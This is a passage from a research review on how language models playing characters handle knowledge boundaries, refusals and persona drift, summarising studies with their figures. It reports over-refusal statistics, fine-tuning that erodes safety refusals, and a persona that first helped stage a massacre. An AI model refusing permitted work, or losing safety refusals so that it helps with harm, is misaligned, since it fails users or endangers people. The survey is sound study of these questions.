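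Three other models in the same test, two from the Qwen3 family and Claude Haiku 4.5, declined 24.4% of the unanswerable questions on average when the search tool behaved normally. An instruction in the prompt raised this only to 32.3%, but a refusal from the tool raised it to 83.7%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern, declining only 3.2% after a refusal from the tool and 17.3% with the instruction. None of these agents was playing a character, but a profile is also an instruction in a prompt, and the models given such instructions here still answered most of the unanswerable questions.

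Developers are also under pressure to make models refuse less. Joad and colleagues, like many researchers, count refusing a harmless request as an error, which they call over-refusal, and some training sets are designed to reduce it. A model trained this way learns to answer harmless requests even when they look suspicious. This might make the smith more willing to discuss the steam engine, but it needn't, because an in-character denial also answers the user.

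### One kind of refusal or several

If a model used one internal mechanism for all refusals, safety training might also help it decline harmless questions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals a model gives because it doesn't know something with refusals it gives for safety reasons.

The researchers wrote 213 sets of four questions, keeping the topic and wording within each set as similar as possible. The questions in a set might be about finding someone's phone number. In one version the person doesn't exist, so the model can't know the number, and in another the person is real but the number is private. The other two change the person so that the model can reasonably answer. They tested three small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and a copy of each with extra training in both kinds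 of refusal.

For each of the two kinds of refusal, they calculated a direction, which is the average difference between the model's internal state on questions it should refuse and on matching questions it should answer. They then compared the two directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. At the layer where the directions were most alike, the score was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. Adding either direction to the internal state generally made the models refuse more questions they would otherwise have answered, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

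A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the model's internal state also recognised refusals due to missing knowledge, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals due to missing knowledge was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The differences between the two kinds became pronounced only in the last layers, where the internal state for safety refusals moved towards words like "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then determines the reason.

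Joad and colleagues found more variety when they compared eleven categories of refusal. The categories included harmful requests, requests too vague to answer, requests for things the model couldn't do, and requests that treated it as a human being. The directions for different categories typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated. These figures are lower than those of Son and colleagues, perhaps because the questions in different categories also differed in topic and wording.

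In practice, the directions had nearly the same effect. Pushing a model along any of the eleven made it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing details. When the researchers removed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests largely disappeared. The models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, impossible or addressed to a human, so these refusals must partly depend on something other than that direction.

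Both studies weaken the claim that a refusal learned on harmful requests can't extend to harmless ones. The model has a general mechanism for refusing many kinds of requests, but something still has to trigger it. Questions that the model can answer but the character can't are not among the eleven categories, and neither study included role-play.

One of the categories would even cause problems for a model playing the smith. An assistant asked what it had for breakfast should decline to answer, or at least correct the assumption that it has a body, but the smith should say that he had bread and ale. A model playing him has to set aside some of the refusals it has learned and add others that it may never have practised.

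### Whether a character inherits the Assistant's refusals

The model may instead learn refusals as part of one particular character. In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, later training refines the Assistant, one of the many characters that a model can already simulate. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If developers reward the model for refusing to help with a crime, it learns that the Assistant is the sort of character who wouldn't help with crimes, and it behaves accordingly in situations that training never covered.

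On this view, refusing is a trait of the Assistant, so a model that switches from playing the Assistant to playing the smith could stop refusing. Marks and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and some of their evidence counts against it. In the coin-toss test, Claude favoured "heads" while writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. In another test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document of extremely dangerous instructions, with no conversation around it, and the model always changed the subject. One explanation they consider is that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes, including the speech of other characters.

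If the Assistant's traits leak into the smith, they might stop him from helping with a crime, but they wouldn't make him puzzled by a steam engine. The Assistant is knowledgeable and eager to help, so a smith who took on those traits would probably explain how to seal a boiler. The persona selection model can therefore predict acceptance whether or not the Assistant's traits carry over, which makes acceptance poor evidence for the theory.

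The theory also suggests how a model might accurately portray a character's ignorance. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. In their example, developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who can truthfully deny knowing, whenever the Olympics come up.

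The smith is like Bob, but with an earlier knowledge cutoff. He has nothing to refuse or hide as long as the model writes from his knowledge and not the Assistant's. If models can do this, as the story of Linda and David suggests, then a smith who remembers the engine is a sign that the model answered as the wrong character, not that it failed to refuse.

Marks and colleagues also warn developers against training a model to feign ignorance. They advise that a model with a confidential system prompt should say it can't reveal the prompt, because training it to claim that it doesn't know would teach it that the Assistant is a liar. A developer who follows this advice may have few examples of a model denying something it knows. The warning wouldn't apply to examples of a character's honest ignorance, since the smith really doesn't know.

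*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) provides some direct evidence that personas affect refusals. In two small models, the internal representation of the model's persona influenced whether a refusal appeared in its reply. The study tested harmful requests, so it doesn't show how a persona affects responses to harmless questions outside the persona's profile.

### Villains who are too nice

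Safety training also seems to affect characters when nobody wants it to. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models play characters at four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables* to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon of *Game of Thrones*. They chose 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 for each level. They told the model it was an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and a scene. Another model scored the performance, taking points off for each inconsistency with the character's personality.

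| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good characters | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The models had most trouble with traits such as deceitfulness and manipulativeness, and often replaced a villain's scheming with crude aggression. Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training. They note that models with a reputation for strong safety training did particularly badly as villains, and that a model's general ranking among users poorly predicted how well it played villains. Describing the character as "you" rather than as a role to play made almost no difference.

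However, they didn't compare the same models before and after safety training, so they can't rule out other causes, such as villains being harder to write. The largest drop also came between flawed but good characters and egoists. Refusals are unlikely to explain that drop, since playing a selfish character usually doesn't require the model to do anything forbidden. A general habit of being considerate and helpful fits it better.

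If Yi and colleagues are right about alignment training in general, the model doesn't stop being the Assistant when it starts a role. That would weaken the suggestion that the smith accepts the engine because the model no longer follows the Assistant's training, and would fit better with the idea that the smith is too much like the Assistant. Yi and colleagues didn't test whether their characters knew things they shouldn't.

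Developers who want a better role-play model often fine-tune an existing one on dialogues between characters, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new examples are harmless. Zhang, Abdullah and their colleagues measured this with Mistral 7B, an older open model. After their most successful kind of safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 10.5% of a set of dangerous requests. Further fine-tuning on harmless data raised this to 70.1%. The new data wasn't role-play, but role-play data could plausibly have the same effect, since fictional characters rarely refuse to take part in the plot.

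One developer found instead that fine-tuning on role-play data made models much better at refusing unsafe requests (*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, 2026). One model's score rose from 42.5 to 73.5 on adversarial requests, which try to trick it into misbehaving, and from 82.0 to 97.7 on political ones. The report says the role-play data taught the models to refuse in high-risk conversations, so the data presumably included examples of characters refusing.

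The two results are compatible if a model learns to refuse whatever its most recent training examples show it refusing, and gradually loses refusals that those examples leave out. The argument about the smith depends on the same assumption. Such training could make a role-play model safer without teaching it anything about what a character in 1125 could know.

### Asking Gandalf about Harry Potter

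The most direct test of whether characters decline harmless questions comes from Liu, An and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me What You Don't Know*. They built a collection called RoleRef, with about 45,000 questions for characters from novels. Many of the questions conflict with the character in one of four ways, which they illustrate with Gandalf, the wizard in *The Lord of the Rings*:

- The question may concern another fictional world, such as who murdered Harry Potter's parents.
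- It may contradict the profile. If the profile says that Gandalf isn't omnipotent, a user might ask how to become as omnipotent as he is.
- It may include a false detail about the story, such as the invisibility spells Gandalf supposedly used to escape the Black Riders.
- It may be about an event that the character missed. A user might ask Gandalf whether he was there when Goldberry said goodbye to Frodo and his friends.

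The collection also includes nearly 12,000 ordinary questions, to catch models that refuse too much. GPT-4o wrote the questions and sample answers, using Wikipedia and the novels. People checked 100 of the examples and found that 93% of the sample answers suited the character's knowledge.

GPT-4o also graded the replies, scoring each from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. The table gives the average scores for six of the eleven models.

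| Model | Ordinary questions | Another fictional world | Contradicts the profile | False detail | Missed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.98 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 1.49 | 1.38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.89 | 1.82 | 1.71 | 1.44 | 1.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.62 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1.61 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.62 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

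These scores average nine criteria. Only two concern refusing or noticing a mistake, and the others cover such things as style, personality and factual accuracy, so the scores aren't refusal rates. A reply that failed those two criteria but was otherwise perfect would still average about 1.56. A score near 2 therefore means the model nearly always declined properly, but a score of 1.2 could reflect several different faults.

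Nine of the eleven models scored at least 1.94 on questions about another fictional world. A question about Harry Potter's parents is as harmless as one about a steam engine, so a model can learn to decline harmless questions while playing a character. The argument from refusal training therefore fails if it means that models can refuse only harmful questions.

The prompt told the models to refuse questions beyond the character's knowledge, so their high scores show only that they can follow an explicit rule. Many profiles contain no such rule. A model playing a smith whose profile gives only his trade, his village and the year may be much less likely to turn down a question about something unfamiliar to him.

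A character can also score well while revealing knowledge it shouldn't have. In the reply that Liu and colleagues consider ideal, Gandalf says "The story of Harry Potter is not part of my world or knowledge." But the user never said that Harry Potter was in a story. Gandalf could only be puzzled by the name, so this reply is a leak by the definitions used for the smith. The graders apparently wanted a clear refusal, which is easier to produce than convincing ignorance.

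### The questions that models fail to turn down

All eleven models did clearly better on questions about another world than on questions about a false detail or a missed event. Harmlessness can't explain this gap, because all of these questions are harmless. The rule about refusing can't explain it either, because the prompt included that rule for every question.

Liu and colleagues offer a different reason. They think models readily notice a conflict with the text in front of them, such as a profile, but often miss a conflict with what they learned in pre-training. To reject the invisibility spells, the model has to remember the journey to Weathertop accurately enough to know that there weren't any. The distinction isn't quite so neat, since Gandalf's profile is unlikely to say that he has never heard of Harry Potter. The model has to use its general knowledge to recognize that Harry Potter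 belongs to another book, but that fact is much better known than where Gandalf was on a particular morning.

To test this explanation, they trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether a question suited the character. It worked much better on questions that were about another world or contradicted the profile than on questions about false details or missed events. They then mapped the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, placing similar states close together. Questions that were about another world or contradicted the profile formed a separate group, which the researchers call the rejection region. Most questions about false details and missed events were mixed in with ordinary questions in what they call the direct response region.

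The map may exaggerate how well the model distinguishes what a character could know from what it could not. The questions about other worlds were written for characters from other novels, so they are full of names that never occur in ordinary questions to Gandalf. A classifier could tell the two kinds of question apart by the names alone. The names would still help explain the scores, since an unexpected name is an easy sign that something is wrong with a question.

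For the smith, the steam engine is probably more like Harry Potter, and the supper at cousin Aldith's is more like the event that Gandalf missed, because the engine stands out among questions about horseshoes and ploughs and the supper doesn't. If so, a rule to refuse anything beyond the smith's knowledge should help much more with the engine than with the supper.

### Pushing a character towards refusal

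Liu and colleagues also tried to make models decline more often without further training. For each character, they gave the model sets of conflicting and ordinary questions and recorded its internal state at every layer. They subtracted the state for each ordinary question from the state for a conflicting one, then averaged the differences to get a direction associated with refusing. They set to zero the parts of this direction that varied too much between pairs of questions.

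For each new question, the method measures how closely the model's internal state, *h*, resembles the refusal direction, *d*. If the resemblance is above a threshold, the method adds λ*d* to *h*, where the number λ sets the strength of the change. Otherwise it leaves *h* unchanged, so that the model still answers ordinary questions as usual.

The researchers compared this with full fine-tuning and LoRA fine-tuning on RoleRef's examples of good answers. The table gives average scores for Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and the two small Llama models.

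| Method | Ordinary questions | Another fictional world | Contradicts the profile | False detail | Missed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Editing the internal state | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

Fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary questions, possibly because it made them too ready to refuse. Editing the internal state avoided nearly all of this loss and improved the other scores by similar amounts. The improvement on questions about another world came almost entirely from Qwen2 7B, which rose from 1.39 to 1.91. The other three models already scored at least 1.94 on these questions, and editing changed their scores by no more than 0.02.

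Pushing these models towards refusal makes them decline harmless questions more often, which suggests they have a usable refusal mechanism that the question alone doesn't always activate. But the gains were small for the questions models found hardest. When five people who enjoyed the novels rated Llama 3 8B's answers, editing raised the score for questions that contradicted the character's profile from 1.62 to 1.78. For questions about events the character had missed, the score was 1.02 with and without editing.

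The design of the method may partly explain this. It acts only when the model's internal state already resembles the one that accompanies refusal, so it can strengthen a weak tendency to refuse but can't create one. If the model represents the supper at cousin Aldith's in the same way as any other supper, the method has nothing to strengthen, and the smith still claims to remember it.

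## Recognising a knowledge boundary and keeping to it

When the smith claims to remember the steam engine, the model may not have recognised that a smith in 1125 couldn't know about it, or it may have recognised this and written the claim anyway. Han and colleagues call these failures of recognition and of compliance, and the reply looks the same in both cases.

All four explanations of acceptance depend on whether the model fails to recognise the boundary or recognises it but fails to keep to it. Sycophancy mainly explains the second failure, in which the model detects that the claim is wrong but agrees because the user seems to want it to. The refusal training explanation also applies when the model detects a problem but has no habit of declining. Storytelling could cause either failure. The user's question might lead the model to treat steam engines as part of this story's England, or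 the model might detect the contradiction and continue the scene anyway. General knowledge helps the model recognise the boundary but also gives it more facts to reveal that the character could not know. If models usually failed to notice the boundary, there would be little need to ask why they ignore it, and a more explicit character profile might solve most of the problem.

To separate failing to recognise a knowledge boundary from failing to keep to it, researchers usually question the model twice. In one conversation, the model plays the character and is asked something the character could not know. In another, the researchers ask the model directly whether the character could know it. If the model gets the direct question right but still answers the other question while playing the character, they count this as a compliance failure. Liu and colleagues instead looked for recognition in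 the model's internal state, and found it far more often for questions about other fictional worlds than for questions about events a character had missed.

### The glove in the church

Zhang's game character revealed what was said in a Spanish conversation that the character couldn't understand. To measure this kind of leak, Zhang wrote 480 short scenes. Each scene is paired with another that differs only in one hidden fact.

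In one scene, the model plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented coastal district. It receives a short description of her and a record of the scene in JSON, a structured data format. In the record, Alex says that the glove is in the church, and a field marks this remark as inaudible to Mira. Her companion then asks what information she got about the item and its location. In the twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell.

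Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had Mira Sen answer that she "heard Alex mention the glove is in the church". In the twin scene, it had her say that she heard him mention the broom in the stairwell. When Zhang asked the same model in a separate conversation whether Mira Sen had heard the remark, it correctly said no both times.

A character might occasionally name the right place by guessing, and the twin scenes correct for this. Each reply gets a score:

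D = I(target) − I(foil)

I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own scene, and 0 otherwise. I(foil) is scored the same way for the object and place from the twin scene. A model that always guessed the church would score 1 in the glove scene and −1 in the broom scene, for an average of 0. Mira Sen's replies both score 1. Zhang averages D over many scenes, reports it in percentage points, and calls it net use. Net use is 100 when every reply reveals its own scene's fact and none mentions the twin's.

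A program scored the replies by searching for 12 places and 12 objects and their synonyms. Human annotators who labelled a sample agreed with the program on 773 of the 782 replies they could classify.

### Models that knew what the character had missed

The first experiment used three characters from a role-playing game. Each was present while someone spoke either English that the record marked as inaudible or a language that the record did not list among the character's languages (Chinese, Japanese or Spanish). Across 11 open models, net use was 66.7 points for the foreign speech and 72.2 points for the inaudible speech. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies mentioned the hidden fact, so the models were clearly taking it from the prompt.

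The models used the content of foreign speech even when the companion didn't ask for it. Net use for foreign speech was 81.7 points when the companion asked what had been said, 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next.

Misreading the record explains little of this. Ten of the 11 models correctly answered that the character couldn't understand the foreign speech in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where the models answered correctly, net use was 68.4 points, slightly higher than across all scenes. GLM-4.7-Flash always answered that the character understood, so its leaks do look like recognition failures. For inaudible speech, nine models did well, but Phi-4 was right in only 34% of scenes and Nemotron-3-Nano in 54%.

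Sometimes the character acknowledged the boundary and crossed it in the same reply. In one reply, the character mentioned an envelope and then said, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

Another experiment added actions the character couldn't see and private messages the character couldn't read. With newly invented characters, net use was 74.7 points for inaudible speech, 35.6 for foreign speech, 60.6 for hidden actions and 72.0 for private messages. The models also used the hidden facts to make the character's decisions, and didn't just mention them carelessly. When four of the models had a character choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact shifted how often the character chose a given place by 49 to 63 points.

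In the first experiment's hidden scenes, a model could have passed the recognition test by always saying that the character had missed the event. With the invented characters, Zhang therefore asked the same question about scenes in which the character could perceive everything. The four models answered about 98% of these balanced questions correctly.

### Larger models and commercial models

Among the smaller models, leaks increased with size. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech rose from 13.9 points with 0.8 billion weights to 82.7 points with 9 billion. In the Gemma-4 family, it rose from 12.8 points in the smallest model to 69.7 points in the 12-billion version. The smallest models may have been worse at understanding the foreign speech or using it in a reply, so their low figures don't necessarily mean they kept secrets better.

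The trend doesn't continue indefinitely. Gemma-4-31B, the largest in its family, had a net use of 45.7 points when the record listed only the character's languages, and 3.1 points when a field stated directly that the character hadn't understood. Most of the commercial models leaked very little in either case.

| Model | Foreign speech | Inaudible speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |
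| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open) | 71.2 | 78.3 |

When the character could hear and understand the speech, the commercial models passed it on about 99% of the time, so they didn't achieve this by saying less. All of them also answered the recognition question correctly in at least 96% of scenes, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's 26 points mostly reflect a failure to comply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in every scene but leaked about as much as the small open models.

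These figures come from the models' lowest available reasoning settings. When Zhang set Claude Sonnet 5.5 to high reasoning effort, its net use for foreign speech fell to 3.0 points, and it still passed on everything the character was allowed to know.

### The same boundary in another format

Two open models had a much lower net use of inaudible speech in the second experiment than in the first. Gemma-4-31B fell from 51 points to 4, and Qwen3.8-27B fell from 60 to 9. The boundary was the same in both experiments, but the prompts presented it differently.

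To find the cause, Zhang started with the simpler prompts from the later experiment and swapped in four features from the first experiment: the general instructions, the character's description, the layout of the scene record and the wording of the question. The table shows net use for inaudible speech.

| Model | Simpler prompt | Largest effect of a single change | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
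| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 62 (layout) | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 68 (description) | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 100 (question) | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | not tested | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 15 (description) | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 (layout or description) | 21 |

The other four commercial models stayed at or below 1 point. No single feature was responsible for the leaks in the remaining models, and a change that made one model leak in most scenes could have almost no effect on another. Gemma-4-31B, for example, hardly reacted to the new character description.

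The wording of the boundary also mattered in the first experiment. Adding a sentence saying that the character didn't speak the language lowered net use across the open models by 32.7 points, but six of them still leaked between 39 and 69 points. A model that keeps the smith ignorant under one profile could therefore fail under another that arranges the same year and trade differently.

### Writing as the author, thinking first and filtering

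Zhang suspected that models leak because they write as a storyteller who sees the whole scene. Fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes things the characters miss, so models have had plenty of practice at continuing a scene with full information. To test this, Zhang told the models to write the character's line as the scene's author. Net use was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for inaudible speech, compared with 82 and 87 when the models played the character and answered the same question. The storytelling explanation predicts this result, but models would also produce it if they simply repeated any answer they found in the prompt.

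Reasoning before the reply rarely helped the open models. On average across the seven that Zhang compared, it made almost no difference to net use of foreign speech and lowered net use of inaudible speech by 8.5 points. Nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, which fell from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse with foreign speech, as its net use rose from 63 to 89 points. In one case it wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", then gave the wallet's location in its reply.

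Zhang got better results with a more specific instruction, which told the models to list only what the character could perceive and understand, then answer from the list. This reduced net use by 64.7% on average, but only models that wrote accurate lists benefited. Four models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, wrote accurate lists and then used almost nothing the character could not know. Six others, in 39% to 93% of cases, listed inaudible speech as something the character had heard. At least four of those six had been right in 87% or more of scenes when asked directly about hearing, so a model can recognise a boundary when asked about it and still miss it in another task.

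The most reliable method used a program, rather than the model's judgement, to remove whatever the character couldn't perceive. It left in what she could perceive, such as Alex appearing to put something away. Net use of the removed information fell from 60.7 points to zero, and the characters still reported what they were entitled to know.

These experiments test whether a character leaks information that the game put in the prompt, not whether it accepts a user's claim. The companion asks about the speech but never tells the character anything false. The remedy is also harder to apply to the smith, because a program can delete a remark he didn't hear but not the visitor's question, which he needs to hear to answer.

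### Shakespeare's smartphone

Han and colleagues applied the same two-part test to things models know from training. They used 40 characters, eight each from English-speaking countries, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia, and two native reviewers per region checked the questions. The model plays the 20 historical characters, and the contemporary ones serve as people they shouldn't know.

A model playing William Shakespeare first gets a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you know what a smartphone is?" In a separate conversation, it gets a multiple-choice question, such as "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" One of the five options is "I cannot answer that question", and choosing it counts as compliance. The battery question presupposes that Shakespeare owns a smartphone, so it is much closer to the question about the uncle's steam engine than anything in Zhang's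 scenes is. Other questions are about people from outside the character's world. For example, Shakespeare is asked who taught chess to Beth Harmon, the heroine of the television series *The Queen's Gambit*.

The table shows how often each model recognised the boundary but answered anyway, and how often it answered without recognising it. The last two columns divide the compliance failures by kind of boundary. All figures are percentages.

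| Model | Recognised but answered | Answered without recognising | Modern things: recognised but answered | People from another world: recognised but answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 8.9 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 | 10.5 | 41.0 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.4 | 21.5 | 18.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.7 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 30.1 |

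Every model failed more often at keeping to a knowledge boundary than at recognising it. The newer commercial models did much better than GPT-4o on questions about smartphones and other modern things, but GPT-5.5 did worse than any other model on questions about people from another world.

To find out whether models were using real knowledge in these cases, Han and colleagues asked the same questions again with the model playing the person concerned, such as Beth Harmon for a question about who taught her chess. Playing Shakespeare, GPT-5.5 had correctly answered 519 questions despite recognising the knowledge boundary. It got 510 of those right when it played the person concerned, so it clearly had the knowledge and had used it in the wrong role.

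GPT-4o behaved differently. It recognised the boundary in 588 cases but gave the true answer in only 60 of them, and it chose the "cannot answer" option 76 times in all 732 questions. In most cases, it had Shakespeare pick a false answer about someone he had never heard of. A preference for giving any answer over none explains these false answers better than general knowledge does.

Some weaknesses in the test could exaggerate the gap. "No" is the right answer to every recognition question, so a model that tends to answer no would appear to recognise boundaries perfectly. The multiple-choice prompt also includes instructions to "select the correct answer" and to choose what the character would most likely say, which conflict when the character doesn't know the answer. GPT-5.5 may have answered some questions as if they were a quiz about *The Queen's Gambit*.

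Han and colleagues also asked GPT-4o both questions in the same conversation. Once it had said that Shakespeare didn't know Beth Harmon, it declined far more often to say who taught her chess. Its compliance with the boundary on questions of this kind rose from 10.4% to 80.6%, though they caution that the model may only have been keeping its answers consistent.

How often models recognised the boundary but answered anyway also varied by the character's region. The average rate across the six models was 56.0% for Spanish characters, 48.6% for characters from English-speaking countries, 45.7% for Chinese, 37.9% for Indonesian and 36.5% for Korean characters. Han and colleagues suggest that models are worse at withholding information about well-documented cultures. The people in the questions came from the same region as the character, so a model might have less information to withhold when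 the region is less familiar. But the models differed greatly, and Qwen3 8B had its highest rate with Korean characters.

### Asking the dead about presidents

The strongest evidence that models fail to recognise a character's knowledge boundary comes from Bai and colleagues, who found that a model playing Marilyn Monroe named a president elected after her death. They had four models play 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked who was president of the United States in various years, from 30 years before each person's death to 30 years after it. They also asked about presidents by number, such as the 46th.

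On questions about the period after the character's death, Llama 3.1 8B abstained (declined or said the character didn't know) 18.7% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstained 9.6% of the time, and Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano each did so less than 3% of the time. About 60% of Llama's abstentions still named a president. Marie Curie, asked about the 46th president, said she didn't know but would ask her husband, then reported that "he told me it's Joe Biden". The models were prompted to output only the answer, which may have made them less likely to say the character didn't know.

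To abstain at the right time, a model needs the correct dates of the event and the character's death, and has to compare them. Even if it had the wrong year of death, its abstentions should increase sharply at some point. But Llama's and Claude's abstentions increased gradually around the year of death, as though neither model was using a definite date.

Bai and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on Llama's internal state to see whether it represented the person as dead or alive. The classifier was right almost every time when the prompt asked Llama to describe the person, but only about 85% of the time when the prompt told Llama that it was the person. Llama's own answers were also less accurate in character. It always answered correctly when asked out of character whether someone was dead, but only 88.9% of the time when asked in character, "Are you dead or alive?" Classifiers for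 particular years were less accurate the closer the year was to the person's death, whether or not Llama was playing a role.

Role-play also made the models less accurate. Outside a role, all four named every president correctly. In a role, Llama was right 92% of the time when it didn't abstain, and accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points for both Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano, while Claude's hardly changed. Accuracy also fell when the models played living people, such as Taylor Swift, so the character's death wasn't the only reason.

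The loss was much larger on yes-or-no questions about when artworks came out, where Llama's accuracy dropped from 85.0% to 38.6%. That is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so Llama was probably leaning towards one answer. If it leaned towards no, some of these errors might reflect an attempt to play someone who had never heard of the work.

Another classifier used the model's internal state to estimate the year a question referred to. When the model was in a role, the classifier's typical error rose from 2.6 to 10.8 years for Llama and from 2.2 to 5.4 years for Gemma, although its estimates still put events in nearly the right order. An error of ten years could easily confuse a model about whether Monroe lived to see a particular president, but it shouldn't matter for a smith who died almost six centuries before the steam engine.

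These changes seem to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' findings. Their prompts barely altered what Llama 3.3 70B represented as true, even though the model always gave a fitting answer about who the character was. But Llama 3.3 70B is far larger than Llama 3.1 8B, and a model's representation of dates could become less accurate without any change in whether it represents light as travelling through an aether.

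Bai and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt that gave the year of the character's death and told the model to compare it with the date of the event and answer only if the event came first. Abstentions on questions about events after the character's death rose by between 66 and 88 percentage points, depending on the model, and responses in which Llama abstained and then answered anyway nearly disappeared. Accuracy on the questions the models answered fell further, by 6 to 14 points. Because the prompt supplied both the date and an instruction to check it, the improvement doesn't show whether the models had lacked the date or hadn't checked it.

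### A persona that denies what still influences it

A persona can also deny knowing something while the model's knowledge of it still affects the answer. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models play people answering consumer surveys. They paired obscure real products and organisations with invented ones that had similar names. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, with the invented "Psyllyer humb".

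The prompt told each persona that it had never heard of the item. The researchers asked personas on two models whether they knew a real item, 96 times per model, and the personas never said yes. In a separate test, personas with the same instruction rated items on a scale from 1 to 7. Real items with favourable facts on record scored 0.32 points higher on average than the invented items they were paired with. The difference appeared in all five models tested, from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families, and ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 points.

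People who had never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to Psyllyer humb, because the second name sounds like a misprint. Lee and colleagues had no human ratings to rule this out. But the personas rated real household chemicals with unfavourable facts on record 0.57 points below their twins, and a preference for natural-sounding names would hardly explain that. This result comes from at most 16 pairs, and in some other categories, real items with unfavourable facts scored higher than their twins.

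Checking for denials would miss this kind of influence, because the smith might say he has never heard of a steam engine and then advise the visitor to stand well back from it.

### After a hundred rounds of conversation

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly asked the model a question or two, but a user may talk to the smith all evening. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues followed seven models through conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life and opinions. Others consisted of ordinary requests people had made to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

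Another model scored each reply for how well it matched the character's background and style, and whether it stayed in character. All three scores declined. With ordinary requests, they were significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered, while they dropped significantly in the interviews only in the final rounds. The scores fell less for larger models, but they fell even for the largest.

The personas became more like the same models with no character. Their answers to personality questions moved towards the models' own, and by the last round 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the two. They also became more cautious. Early on, the personas answered harmful requests more often than the plain models did, but this difference shrank as the conversations continued. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first helped a user stage a massacre for a television show but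 refused after 102 rounds.

The models could still process the character's description, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that its effect weakens as the conversation grows. This looks more like a problem of keeping to the knowledge boundary than of recognising it, though nobody asked the models in round 90 what the character could know. The background score measured whether replies contradicted the character's history, and the questions weren't designed to go beyond the character's knowledge.

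If the smith drifts in the same way, a visitor who spends an hour asking him for recipes and travel plans will increasingly be talking to the Assistant. This makes him more likely to give a well-informed answer about steam engines instead of being puzzled. In Zhang's scenes, a much shorter delay increased some leaks, with net use for foreign speech rising by 15.6 points after only four neutral exchanges.

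### How much of the failure is recognition

By the usual definition, most of the measured failures are failures to keep to a boundary the model has recognised. In Han and colleagues' experiment, 61% to 94% of wrong answers, depending on the model, came after the model had correctly said that the character didn't know the person or thing in question. Zhang's results also suggest that misreading the boundary causes only a minority of leaks.

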